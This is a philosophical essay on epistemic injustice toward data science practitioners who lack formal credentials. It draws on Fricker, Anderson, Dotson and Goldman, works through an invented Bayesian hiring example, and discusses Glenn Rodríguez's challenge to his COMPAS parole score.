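# Epistemic injustice and the marginalisation of non-formal knowledge in data science and AI

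## Epistemic injustice, data science and non-formal knowledge

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to someone in their capacity as a knower. A jury commits it by disbelieving a truthful witness because the witness is black, and a doctor commits it by discounting a patient's report of pain because the patient is a woman. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term in 1998, and it came into wide use after her book *Epistemic Injustice* appeared in 2007. Researchers now apply the concept in medicine, education, law and computing.

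Philosophers who write about data science have mostly focused on the people whom data systems score and sort. They have paid less attention to data science practitioners, some of whom are self-taught, hold no relevant degree or do not work for a well-known employer. If colleagues and employers believe these practitioners less than they should, the harm may extend beyond them, because the field may never learn of problems that only they would have noticed.

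### Fricker's two forms

Testimonial injustice means giving a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about their social identity. In the chapter *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) explains that listeners who do not know a speaker well ordinarily have to judge quickly whether the speaker is sincere and competent, so they fall back on stereotypes. She defines these as widely held associations between a social group and an attribute. Many are harmless and even useful, such as the belief that family doctors know about illness. A prejudiced stereotype, however, persists despite evidence against it and lowers the listener's estimate of the speaker before the speaker has given any reason for doubt.

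In Fricker's terms, a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a listener gives them less credibility than the evidence warrants. Prejudice can also produce a credibility excess, in which the listener trusts a speaker too much, perhaps because of an upper-class accent.

Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, an all-white jury tries Tom Robinson, a young black man, on a charge of raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer shows that whoever beat Ewell led with the left fist, and that a boyhood accident disabled Robinson's left arm. The prosecutor then asks Robinson why he used to do odd jobs for her without pay. He truthfully answers that he felt sorry for her. This ruins his defence, because the jurors cannot accept a black man's pity for a white girl, and they convict him. Fricker thinks the jurors sincerely believe he is guilty,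 because prejudice has distorted how they weigh the evidence. People can therefore commit testimonial injustice while believing they are being fair.

Fricker treats a credibility deficit without prejudice as a mistake, not an injustice. She imagines an ethicist talking to an academic she has seen listed under medical sciences on a university website. When he offers a firm opinion on a technical question in ethics, the ethicist discounts it, unaware that he specialises in medical ethics. Fricker considers this an innocent error, and she would still not call it an injustice if the ethicist's web search had been careless. The ethicist relied on a credibility marker, a sign used to judge whether someone knows what they are talking about, such as a degree, an employer or a publication. Data science relies heavily on such markers, and Fricker's definition does not by itself settle when doubt based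 on them is unjust.

Prejudices also differ in reach. In *Think Interview* (2023), Fricker and Law discuss what Fricker calls "tracker" prejudices, such as racism, which follow a person through school, work and politics and produce systematic injustice. Other prejudices stay within one setting. In *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, McWilliams recounts Fricker's example of journal referees who dislike a research method and so give too little credit to anyone who uses it. Fricker also treats it as testimonial injustice when someone never gets to speak because prejudiced people do not think to ask them.

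Philosophers disagree about whether too much credibility can also be an injustice. Fricker holds that a single instance of excess wrongs nobody as a knower, although a lifetime of flattery might make a privileged person arrogant and closed-minded. She argues that credibility, unlike money, is not generally scarce, so there is no puzzle about how to distribute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* reports that José Medina and Emmalon Davis, among others, disagree. One of Davis's examples is the stereotype that Asian people are good at mathematics, which is flattering but still stops listeners from seeing individuals and narrows what they let a speaker contribute. Fricker's point about supply also looks weaker in a workplace than in a conversation. An employer with one post to fill has to compare candidates, and inflated trust in the graduate of a famous university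 can deprive somebody else of the job.

Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people cannot understand or convey their experience because their group had no fair part in shaping shared concepts. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before it had a name. In the early 1970s Carmita Wood left her job in the nuclear physics department at Cornell University after persistent, unwanted sexual advances. On Fricker's account, women in Wood's position could not fully explain what was wrong, to employers or even to themselves, until they met in groups, compared experiences and found a term for it. The men who harassed them also lacked the concept but were not harmed by its absence.

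A gap in vocabulary is not enough for an injustice of this kind. In the Fricker and Law interview, Fricker points out that any expert group uses concepts that outsiders do not fully grasp. A nurse who cannot follow a meeting of statisticians has suffered no injustice on that ground alone. Whether there is an injustice depends on why the shared concepts are incomplete, and whether unequal power kept the nurse's group from adding to them.

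### Earlier accounts and the dispute over credit

Black feminist and postcolonial writers had described these wrongs long before 2007. McWilliams gives several examples. Sojourner Truth complained in 1867 that people talked a great deal about the rights of black men and said nothing about those of black women. Anna Julia Cooper, writing in 1892, called the black woman the "mute and voiceless note" in an already silenced South. Gayatri Spivak later used the term epistemic violence for the ways colonial rule keeps colonised people from speaking for themselves. *Feminism and epistemic injustice*, a 2021 handbook chapter, traces the theme in the work of feminists of color from the seventeenth century onward. Fricker acknowledges in the interview with Law that many people had described the experience before her, in other settings and theoretical terms.

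Some critics see the late uptake of the idea of epistemic injustice as itself an example of epistemic injustice. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, quotes the philosopher Rachel McKinnon on the "deep irony" that the topic won wide attention through Fricker's work while a large body of mostly black feminist thought went unacknowledged. Davis examines how, when a marginalised group's ideas do spread, the group may lose the credit and the benefits may go mainly to people who already have power. One of Davis's historical examples is an essay on votes for women that appeared in 1851 under John Stuart Mill's name, though scholars now widely believe that Harriet Taylor wrote it.

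Berenstain argues in *White Feminist Gaslighting* that Fricker is wrong to present a group at Cornell in the 1970s as the first people to understand sexual harassment, because women of color had theorised it for as long as they had experienced it. If Berenstain is right, Fricker's example is at least partly a case of people with more power ignoring a concept that some women already had. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this contributory injustice, which means refusing to use concepts that a marginalised group already has, so that its contributions are not taken up. Any remedy should take this difference into account, since people who already have the words for their situation mainly need others to use them.

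### What data scientists do, and how the title spread

Data scientists collect, clean and analyse data, and many of them build software that acts on the results. Much of this work uses machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which a program finds a pattern in past cases and applies it to new ones. Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether a tumour is malignant. A data scientist takes the records of patients with known diagnoses and chooses which features to include, such as age and tumour length. An algorithm then adjusts the weight of each feature until its predictions fit those diagnoses as closely as possible. Because the algorithm contains no theory of cancer, its usefulness depends on the people who chose the features, recorded them and made the diagnoses, and some of their knowledge is medical rather than mathematical.

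The job title "data scientist" is recent in its present sense. According to *2008*, a chapter of an online history of the field, people had used the term in scientific computing and statistics for decades, but it became popular after Jeff Hammerbacher at Facebook and DJ Patil at LinkedIn adopted it for their teams in 2008. Patil (2011), in *Building data science teams*, recalls that "business analyst" seemed too limiting, while "research scientist" suggested people in isolated laboratories whose work might take years to affect a product. Hammerbacher wanted a name for someone who might write a data-processing program, design a hypothesis test and explain the results to colleagues in one day. Nextgov's *The Origins of The Job Title 'Data Scientist'* (2018) reports that a human resources department also played a part in the naming. It adds that Google and Yahoo both rejected Patil, despite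 his doctorate in mathematics, and that eBay hired him because his mother knew someone there.

Kate Losse, an early Facebook employee quoted in Model View Culture's *Data Scientists*, remembered the change as sudden: "in 2007 there was no data science and in 2008 there was." Patil and the management scholar Thomas Davenport recall in MIT's *Is Data Scientist Still the Sexiest Job of the 21st Century?* (2022) that demand at first came largely from the San Francisco Bay Area and a few other coastal cities. The title refers to their 2012 magazine article, which made the job famous. Dice's *Data Scientist* (2022) reports that advertisements for data scientists on the job site Indeed had risen by 256 percent by 2019.

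The title "data scientist" spread without a licence or an agreed course of study. Drew Conway's much-copied diagram places data science where hacking skills, mathematical and statistical knowledge, and subject expertise overlap. After a planning meeting in 2010, he was struck by the "utter lack of agreement" about what a curriculum would contain. O'Reilly Media's *A brief look at data science's past and future* recounts that early practitioners mostly learned on the job, and that training and certification programmes multiplied only after the title had caught on. Davenport himself soon decided that calling oneself a data scientist meant "not much", in Machine Learning Times' *It's Already Time to Kill the "Data Scientist" Title*. Around 2021 Norton, a manager at IBM, still described building a profession, with ethical standards and specialised knowledge, as the work of the past several years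 in *Data scientist is a profession not just a job*.

Data scientists don't need a licence as surgeons do, so employers must decide what the job title means and judge who qualifies from degrees, past employers, published code or an interview. Working data scientists also help decide who counts as one of them. The lack of a fixed test has let in people without the usual credentials, but it may also leave more room for prejudice. That possibility is a reason to look for injustice in the field, but it doesn't prove that injustice exists.

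### Kinds of non-formal knowledge

Non-formal knowledge is gained through practice, experience or community life, and is not certified by a degree or recorded in recognised publications. The term covers several quite different kinds of knowledge, and a sceptic would need different evidence for each.

Self-taught technical skill is the easiest kind of non-formal knowledge to check, because others can run the code. Someone who learned statistics and programming from free courses may know much the same things as a graduate. Tacit skill is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as an experienced analyst's sense that a column of figures looks wrong. People can see it in the analyst's work, but it rarely shows on an application form.

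Domain experience is familiarity with the field where the results will be used. Patil gives an example from fraud detection. An IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, is of limited use by itself, but someone who knows how fraud works can turn it into something informative, such as the number of bad actors recently seen at that address or whether the address is typical for the time of day. Domain experience is often non-formal only from the data scientist's point of view. A nurse is licensed to practise nursing, but a software team may give that licence little weight.

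Lived experience is what people know from having gone through something, such as an illness or homelessness. Outsiders cannot repeat the experience, so they depend largely on testimony. Local or Indigenous knowledge belongs to a community and often concerns a particular place. The community may have its own rules about who can teach it and what makes a source reliable.

Ajmani, Foriest and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Knowledge is Valued?*, describe how rules about sources can shut out people whose knowledge comes from their own lives. In their hypothetical example, a researcher wants to correct the pronouns in their own Wikipedia article. A personal web page does not count as a source, so the researcher has to find something like a published interview, and then someone else to make the edit. The study draws on a workshop in which 14 researchers of online collaboration wrote about their own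 encounters with epistemic injustice and analysed the accounts together. Its three detailed cases concern transgender healthcare online, a Reddit forum for bisexual people, and Indigenous ways of knowing on a Reddit history forum. First-hand accounts from a small group with a prior interest in the subject can show how an exclusion works, but not how common it is.

### Whose credibility is at stake

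Uncredentialled practitioners do data or AI work without the degree, title or affiliation usually expected. The issue for them is whether others accept them as competent members of the occupation.

Domain experts and data workers, by contrast, often already take part in a project. A domain expert, such as a nurse or a farmer, knows the field that an AI system will serve, whether or not they could build the system. A data worker collects, cleans or labels data, usually with lower pay and status than those who build models. Both may know that a dataset is misleading, but this knowledge helps only if the people who build the model ask for it and act on it.

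People described by data, such as patients, borrowers and defendants, may have no part in the project. They risk having a record or score outweigh their own account of themselves.

The same person can belong to more than one of these groups, such as a nurse who taught herself to program and is also a patient, but findings about one group do not automatically hold for another. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which healthcare providers disbelieved women about how much pain they were in. That is evidence about patients and about prejudice against women, but it does not show whether a hiring manager underrates a self-taught programmer, because the missing degree might be a fair, if weak, reason for doubt, and the programmer can answer the doubt by writing a program.

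## Philosophical argument: when is it unjust to doubt a practitioner without credentials?

A relevant degree is evidence of competence, because universities teach statistics and programming and fail some of the students who cannot learn them. An employer who knows only that one of two applicants has such a degree therefore has a reason to trust that applicant more, and doing so does not seem unjust.

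Fricker's definition seems to support the employer. Under it, a credibility deficit counts as testimonial injustice only when "identity prejudice" causes it. Jennifer Lackey, in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), explains this as prejudice against someone for belonging to a social group. A manager who trusts a self-taught programmer slightly less than a graduate may have no such prejudice, and may not be underrating the programmer.

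People without degrees are not obviously a social group in this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions gender, political identity and socioeconomic class as grounds on which people lose credibility. Of these, class is the most closely linked to education, since money and family background affect who goes to university. Suppose a manager hears an applicant's working-class accent, learns that she has no degree and decides that the applicant can't be very bright. The manager is prejudiced against her class and is using the missing degree as an excuse. A manager who has the same mild doubt about every applicant without a degree, rich or poor, is harder to accuse of prejudice.

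### How a novice can identify an expert

Many people who hire or consult a data scientist cannot check the work themselves. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) analyses their situation as that of a novice who must choose between two self-declared experts who disagree. Specialists can assess each other using their own views of the subject, but the novice has no views she trusts enough to use. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new questions. A person can meet this definition without a degree or fail to meet it despite a great reputation.

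The novice still has some evidence. Goldman lists the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (which include credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and track records. The arguments are of limited help because the novice can't verify most of their technical claims. She can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, which Goldman accepts as a fair but inconclusive sign of superior knowledge. He warns, however, that practised debaters may sound better informed than they are. A self-taught analyst who has rarely had to defend her work aloud could therefore seem less knowledgeable than a weaker analyst who has spent years in seminars.

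Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts. Certifiers award a qualification when they are satisfied that a trainee has mastered the methods and facts that they themselves consider fundamental. That gives a degree real value as evidence, but Goldman also shows when further endorsements add nothing. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from a thousand followers. To put it in terms of probability, let H be the claim at issue, and suppose that X already believes it. The agreement of another person, Y, supports H further only if

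P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

Endorsements on a CV can fail this test. If a well-known company hires every graduate of a certain department, regardless of ability, a job there is no evidence of a graduate's competence beyond the degree itself, and an interviewer who gives credit for both is counting the department's judgement twice.

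Certifiers may also share a bias. Goldman, drawing on feminist epistemologists, argues that people in a field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather some of the evidence, or to see why it matters. A novice can hardly detect this, because everyone she might ask has the same bias. Goldman also cites Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where credentials are common but, Dawes argued, the expertise behind them is scientifically doubtful.

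An expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for deciding whether to trust them. Ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right can earn the trust of people who could not have made them. Much of data science consists of predictions that can be checked in this way. A shopkeeper who can't follow how a sales forecast was made can compare it with actual sales a month later. This should help self-taught practitioners, although someone first has to give them forecasts to make. Some predictions also can't be checked. For example, a bank that refuses a loan does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

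On this analysis, employers can reasonably rely on a degree when they have no better evidence, but doing so is much less reasonable when they could look at the applicant's past work.

### Unequal access to credibility markers

Goldman's novice takes credentials as given, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson was more concerned with how people come to have them. In a 2012 paper, she argued that epistemic injustice can arise even when no listener has done anything wrong. Christman (2012) explains in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"* that she distinguishes transactional injustice, which one person does to another in a particular exchange, from structural injustice, which arises from institutions and social rules.

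Anderson describes three sources of structural injustice: unequal access to credibility markers, ethnocentrism (favouring one's own group) and a "shared reality bias" (the tendency of people who spend time together to come to see things alike). None of these requires malice. In any one conversation, it can be harmless to use education as a rough guide to knowledge or to feel at ease with familiar people. But in a segregated society, these habits add up to a large disadvantage for people outside the group. Asking individuals to watch their own behaviour may achieve little, because they don't connect what feels familiar with who lives and works near them. A data team that recruits through its members' friends could unintentionally produce the same pattern.

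Holroyd and Puddifoot, in *Epistemic injustice and implicit bias*, give the clear example of Mary Jackson, who worked at NASA around 1960. She showed great flair for engineering but could not work there as an engineer without formal qualifications. The classes she needed were held at a whites-only school. Jackson went to court to get into them and succeeded, after effort and indignities that no white student had to face. A NASA manager who required the same qualifications of everyone might have had no prejudice, but would still have turned Jackson away for lacking qualifications that segregation made harder for her to get.

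Employers also issue markers. Holroyd and Puddifoot take an example from *Hidden Figures*, a 2016 film about Jackson and two of her colleagues. In the film, Dorothy Vaughan in effect supervises a team of black women who do calculations by hand, but NASA denies her the title of supervisor. People are more likely to underrate her later because she lacks the title. Something similar could happen in data science if a company calls one employee a data scientist and another a data analyst for much the same work. In another scene from the film, a hostile police officer changes his tone as soon as Jackson, Vaughan and Katherine Goble show their NASA passes. A marker can protect someone from prejudice, so lacking one probably does the most harm to the people whom others are readiest to doubt.

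Fricker's 2007 book gave priority to the ethical virtues of individual listeners as a remedy, while Anderson thought some of these harms needed changes to institutions. Fricker has since moved towards Anderson's view. In the abstract of a keynote for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference, she credits Anderson with expanding the concept of testimonial injustice from something purely transactional to something that can also be structural. Christman adds that institutional remedies depend on individual support, and he blames part of the trouble affirmative action has met in the United States on white people who did not share its aims. A company that drops its degree requirement may likewise change little if its interviewers think the new policy is a mistake.

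### An invented hiring example

Some invented numbers help to separate these cases. Suppose 60 percent of applicants with degrees are competent, compared with 40 percent of those without. The hiring panel can set a work sample, such as cleaning a messy dataset and using it to make a simple prediction. With or without a degree, 90 percent of competent applicants and 30 percent of incompetent applicants pass.

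Take 100 applicants without degrees. Forty are competent, and 36 of those pass. Sixty are incompetent, and 18 of those pass. That makes 54 passes, of which 36, or 67 percent, come from competent people. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(competent | pass) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

An applicant without a degree who passes the test is therefore more likely to be competent than an untested graduate, whose probability of being competent is 60 percent. That probability rises to 82 percent for a graduate who also passes, so a panel with one post to fill can still reasonably prefer the graduate when both have passed.

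Now compare three panels that each see an applicant without a degree pass the sample.

| Panel | Estimate before the sample | Estimate after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from the correct figure | 40% | 67% |
| Starts too low | 20% | 43% |
| Ignores the sample | 40% | 40% |

The panel that starts too low, at 20 percent, leaves the applicant with a credibility deficit of about 24 percentage points. If the members start there because they think people from poor families are slow, and would go on thinking so whatever the evidence, she suffers testimonial injustice. If they took the figure from an out-of-date survey, Fricker would call it an innocent mistake. In both cases the applicant has to do extra work. Passing a second, independent sample would bring her to 69 percent with this panel, about what she deserved after the first.

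The panel that ignores the sample produces a slightly larger deficit, about 27 points. It commits testimonial injustice if it ignored the sample out of prejudice, for instance if it would have read the same work from an applicant with a different accent. If it ran out of time and threw away everybody's samples, it was careless, and the applicant can fairly complain about the process but not of testimonial injustice.

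Structural injustice can occur even when the panel's estimates are accurate. Suppose the panel has no work sample and prefers a graduate with a 60 percent chance of being competent to a non-graduate with a 40 percent chance. If many of the competent non-graduates missed university because they could not afford it, then on Anderson's account the panel is passing on an injustice that began elsewhere. If the panel ranks an applicant below a graduate, but that applicant turned down a university place they could afford, they have suffered neither kind of injustice.

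The example also assumes that the work sample is equally fair to everyone. Suppose that competent people without degrees passed only 70 percent of the time, because the instructions used terms that people mostly learn at university. Twelve of the 40 would then fail instead of four, and a pass would raise the estimate to only 61 percent. Employers rarely know any of these percentages, so experiments that measure how much credentials sway evaluators matter to the argument.

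### Discrimination or unfair distribution

Anderson's account raises the question of why, if the fault lies in the cost of university, we should call the result an epistemic injustice and not simply the product of an unjust education system. Philosophers' answers depend on whether they think epistemic injustice is only a matter of discrimination or also one of distribution.

On the discriminatory reading, epistemic injustice means treating someone as less of a knower than she is. The distributive reading also includes the unfair division of epistemic goods such as education and information. David Coady, in a 2010 article cited in the University of Bristol's reading list on the subject, argues that distributive epistemic injustice is important in its own right. Fricker originally saw little in it that was distinctively epistemic, but later accepted it as a second category. In *Evolving concepts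 of epistemic injustice* (2017), she acknowledges that use of the term has spread a little beyond what she originally intended, and thinks there was good reason for this.

Symons and Alvarado (2022), in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, defend the discriminatory reading. They worry that focusing on who gets what will hide a harm that can occur even when the victim gains. Their example is the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*, in which a teacher gives Chris, a black pupil, extra help because she assumes he is deprived and not very able. She also applies on his behalf for a scholarship reserved for children of single parents who rent their homes. When he tells her he has two parents who own their house, she answers, "Sure you do." Chris receives more than his share of the teacher's time, but she still refuses to believe him about his own family.

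The example shows that discrimination can occur without material loss, but not that unfair distribution is unimportant or isn't epistemic. A would-be data scientist who never had access to a computer, a teacher or a decent dataset may lack skills she could have acquired, and everyone who judges her work weak may be right. She has no complaint on the discriminatory reading, but she may have a serious one on the distributive reading. The distributive reading also covers inequality between rich and poor countries in who gets to write about AI ethics.

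Supporters of the distributive reading still have to decide what to count. *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice* follows the economist Amartya Sen, who criticised John Rawls for measuring justice by the goods people hold rather than by what they are actually able to do and be. Two people may have the same access to a free online machine learning course, but one has quiet evenings and the other has two jobs and three children. A count of resources would treat them as equal, even though the second person can realistically learn less.

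Distinguishing discrimination from unfair distribution is useful because they call for different remedies. Training interviewers to recognise prejudice does not help a person who could not afford to study, and a competent person whose work sample nobody reads gains nothing from a scholarship fund.

Symons and Alvarado also widen the discriminatory reading in a way that could matter to uncredentialled practitioners. They describe an imaginary university dean deciding whether to match a rival's offer to an art historian. An analytics program predicts that losing her would not affect the university's reputation. The head of her department insists that it would be a serious loss, but the dean follows the program. By the standards of art history her record is good: essays in edited volumes and exhibition catalogues, three highly cited articles from four years ago, two newer ones, and considerable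 work for her field. But software of this kind often relies on citation counts and leaves out catalogues.

In Symons and Alvarado's example, the program judges art historians no better than the head of department does, and they conclude that the head suffers a mild testimonial injustice because of a subordinate place in the university's hierarchy. If the program did judge better, they say, the head should defer to it and would suffer no wrong. To make their conclusion plausible, they replace the program with a consultant who knows nothing about art history and arrives with a checklist and a calculator. A dean who preferred the consultant's score to the head's judgement would obviously be making a mistake.

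The dean makes a mistake, but it is less clear that the mistake is an injustice of Fricker's kind. The dean trusts numbers too much but shows no prejudice against department heads as a group. If a low place in a hierarchy is enough for testimonial injustice, then a self-taught analyst also suffers it when her manager wrongly overrules her in favour of a software package, whatever her race, sex or class. The concept would then cover many more workplace disputes, including some that look like ordinary bad management.

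### Silence, and ideas that nobody takes up

In all the cases so far, someone speaks or hands in work and gets too little credit. Kristie Dotson describes two wrongs that a hiring panel might never notice.

Kristie Dotson calls one form of silencing testimonial smothering. A speaker who expects a hostile or uncomprehending reception cuts her testimony short or withholds it. For example, a former care worker who has taught herself data analysis might join a team that predicts which elderly patients will fall. She suspects that the records undercount falls at night, when few staff are on duty to write them down. The team has laughed off her last two remarks about life on the ward, so this time she says nothing. Nobody has disbelieved her, and a review of the team's meetings would find no sign of a problem. Her silence still harms her and the patients, and makes the model worse.

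In Dotson's cases of smothering, people stay silent because their audience's ignorance has made it unsafe or useless to speak. Silence alone does not prove smothering, since people also keep quiet because they are tired or unsure of their facts. An outsider would usually have to ask people why they stayed silent, so interviews are better evidence of smothering than records of what people said.

Dotson's other concept is contributory injustice, the refusal to use a marginalised group's own concepts. Suppose the hospital's database has a code, "non-compliant", for patients who miss appointments. The care workers have long distinguished patients who refuse treatment from patients who can't get a lift. They explain this to the data team, which keeps the single code because that is how the field has always done it. The team may find the care workers credible as individuals, but it refuses to adopt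 their distinction, and the resulting model will treat a transport problem as a character flaw.

A team can have good reasons to turn down a proposed category. The category may be impossible to record reliably, or it may split the data into groups too small to analyse. Contributory injustice occurs only when the powerful group should have known better and chose not to learn. If a team tried the care workers' distinction on a few hundred records and found that nobody could apply it consistently, the team would do nothing wrong by rejecting it.

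### Measuring a credibility shortfall

Some researchers have tried to turn these ideas into mathematics. Villa, Quaresmini and colleagues (2025), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish a person's reliability, meaning how much others should believe her, from her credibility, meaning how much they do believe her. Both run from 0 to 1. In their model, society halves a person's credibility for each marginalised group that she belongs to:

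credibility = reliability × 0.5ⁿ,

where n is the number of groups. An engineer with a reliability of 0.8 who is both black and a woman would have a credibility of only 0.2. A listener who belongs to the same groups cancels the discount. A network of people is epistemically fair if everybody's credibility with everybody else equals their reliability. This doesn't mean equal credibility for all, because some people do know more than others.

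Villa and colleagues use the formula to study how new technologies spread. Each person in the model adopts a technology once enough of her neighbours have done so, with each neighbour weighted by credibility. Suppose someone adopts when half of the weighted opinion around her is in favour, and she has two neighbours, each with a reliability of 0.8. If one of them adopts and there is no prejudice, the adopter has 0.8 of a total weight of 1.6, which is exactly half, so she follows. If prejudice has cut the adopter's credibility to 0.2, the share is 0.2 out of 1.0, or a fifth, and the innovation stops there. Prejudice against a few people can therefore keep a good idea from many others.

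However, it is only an assumption that being a woman and being black each halve a person's credibility, and that the two effects multiply. The formula also has no term for a missing degree.

Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, offer a more general definition. They describe an epistemic deficit as the distance between an ideal condition, I*, and the actual one, I:

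Δ = |I* − I|.

For testimonial injustice, the ideal is the speaker's reliability and the actual condition is the credibility she receives. For testimonial smothering, the ideal is everything the speaker could safely have shared in good conditions, and the actual condition is what she did share. For contributory injustice, the deficit is the part of a marginalised group's concepts that the wider community fails to take up. One of the scheme's deficits measures how far institutions limit a person's access to education, which is close to Anderson's concern.

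The hiring example shows that such a measure can give the size of a deficit but not its cause, which investigators still have to find out. The panel that started too low because of class prejudice was 24 points off. The panel that threw away every sample for lack of time was 27 points off, though it committed no testimonial injustice. Quaresmini and colleagues recognise this limit and count a deficit as an injustice only when it is systematic and follows from identity-based prejudice. They leave open what makes the underlying relations wrong.

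Choosing the ideal against which to measure a credibility deficit is difficult too. If the ideal is the credibility that the evidence supports, the accurate panel in the hiring example has a deficit of zero. If it is set by the applicant's true ability, which no panel can observe directly, even the accurate panel gives a competent applicant too little credibility, because it is only 67 percent sure that she is competent. Software that ranks people could log the credibility it assigns to each person, but nobody has a comparable record of how much each person deserved.

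### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

The real case of Glenn Rodríguez tests the concepts harder. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who was working at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described it in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017). Rodríguez had spent 26 years in prison for his part, at age sixteen, in an armed robbery that left a man dead. He had taken college classes, trained service dogs for wounded veterans and gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016 the parole board turned him down, citing his high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk a prisoner poses. Its maker, Northpointe, treated the weight of each input as a trade secret.

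Rodríguez knew that one answer on his form was wrong. Question 19 asks the prison's evaluator whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues", and his evaluator had ticked yes. He did not know whether this mattered, so he asked other prisoners with similar backgrounds to show him their results. One man's answers matched his own on everything except question 19. Then the prison reassessed another man, changing only that answer from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale.

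This is a rough version of a standard way to examine a program whose workings are hidden, which is to change one input and see whether the output changes. Two comparisons can't establish how COMPAS treats question 19 in general, and Symons and Alvarado accept that without access to the program they cannot judge whether it caused his high score. But the evidence was easily strong enough to justify rerunning his assessment with the right answer.

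That never happened. Rodríguez complained to a supervisor, and the prison's rehabilitation coordinator wrote back agreeing that the answer should change before his next hearing. He waited, wrote to lawyers and filed a formal grievance, but nobody corrected the score. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same score and argued that it did not represent him. The board granted him parole, and according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), also by Wexler, he left prison in mid-May.

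Symons and Alvarado regard the case first as hermeneutical injustice, because the program's secrecy kept Rodríguez from understanding what had happened to him, and then as testimonial injustice. They acknowledge that the parole board and the lawyers could not examine how COMPAS worked either, but point out that only Rodríguez was subject to its results. The hermeneutical label fits loosely, because Carmita Wood lacked a concept for what her harasser was doing, while Rodríguez had every concept he needed, including that of a wrong answer on a form. He lacked information that a company was keeping from him, which Coady's distributive reading describes more directly.

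The testimonial part of their analysis depends on a detail that their source does not support. In their version, the supervisor wrote to the prison system urging a new assessment, and the authorities trusted the algorithm over the supervisor. In Wexler's account, the coordinator wrote to Rodríguez himself. She does not report that anyone preferred the score to the coordinator's opinion, so bureaucratic inertia could explain the failure just as well. Fricker's *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* offers a better way to put the complaint. She argues that public institutions such as complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice, because people who can't get a fair hearing can't contest what is done to them. Rodríguez had a well-supported grievance, but the prison had no working procedure for acting on it.

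Rodríguez's method also depended on having other prisoners to compare himself with. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that personalised systems isolate people from one another, so someone who sees only advertisements for badly paid jobs cannot know that others see advertisements for better ones. They call this epistemic fragmentation. Rodríguez, unlike an online customer, spent years among people whom the same program had scored and who were willing to share their forms.

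Rodríguez's case is relevant because he analysed data with no qualifications for it, his result was easy to check, and the people who could have checked it did not. A hiring panel makes the same error when it ignores a work sample. His case is not evidence of how employers treat self-taught data scientists, however, because he was the subject of the data rather than a practitioner looking for work.

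### Is every rejection an injustice?

Critics can object that the concept has become too broad. If prejudice, expensive universities, secret software and overruled department heads all count, then anyone who fails to get a job in data science can claim to be a victim of epistemic injustice, and the accusation loses its force. The University of Bristol's list includes a 2010 critique in which Ishani Maitra already found Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice too broad in one respect and too narrow in another.

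Fricker wants to keep the term "epistemic injustice" fairly strict. Symons and Alvarado report her example of someone who deliberately ruins a second person's credibility in the eyes of a third. The deceiver knows that the victim is trustworthy, so he wrongs her in a different way from someone who sincerely underrates her. A recruiter who lies about a strong applicant to get a friend the job is dishonest, and we don't need a theory of epistemic injustice to say so.

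Christman supports the objection with a different argument. When a group complains that nobody understands it, listeners often can't tell at the time whether they are failing to recognise a genuine interest or correctly resisting special pleading. He gives the example of people who want surgeons to amputate a healthy limb because it feels alien to them. Whether doctors who refuse are wrongly failing to listen depends on the outcome of a medical and ethical debate, on which Christman takes no position. He says we cannot assume that someone has been unjustly left out of a discussion until that discussion is over.

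Christman's warning implies that rejecting a data science practitioner's method does not in itself wrong the practitioner. Some self-taught practitioners have bad ideas, as some professors do. But the difficulty he raises is greatest where nobody knows how to settle the question, and technical questions are often easier to settle. A team can run the code, compare the forecast with what happened, or correct one answer on a questionnaire and look at the new score. When a check takes so little effort, a team needs a reason to refuse it. Claims that come from lived experience are harder to test, so his caution applies more strongly to them.

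The objection is also much weaker if the person making the accusation has to say which injustice she means. A charge of testimonial injustice requires showing a credibility deficit and a prejudice behind it. Evidence of prejudice might be that the same panel believed equally good work from someone else. A charge of structural injustice requires explaining how the person came to lack the marker and why that was unfair. This charge is directed at institutions and need not accuse the interviewer of anything.

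Many rejections fail both tests. Of the 100 applicants without degrees in the hiring example, 46 fail the work sample, and 42 of those are not competent. The other four are competent but performed poorly that day. If the applicants had a fair chance to study and the panel read their work with an open mind, it wronged none of them, even though it rejected four competent people by mistake.

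## Interviews with data scientists about who belongs to the occupation

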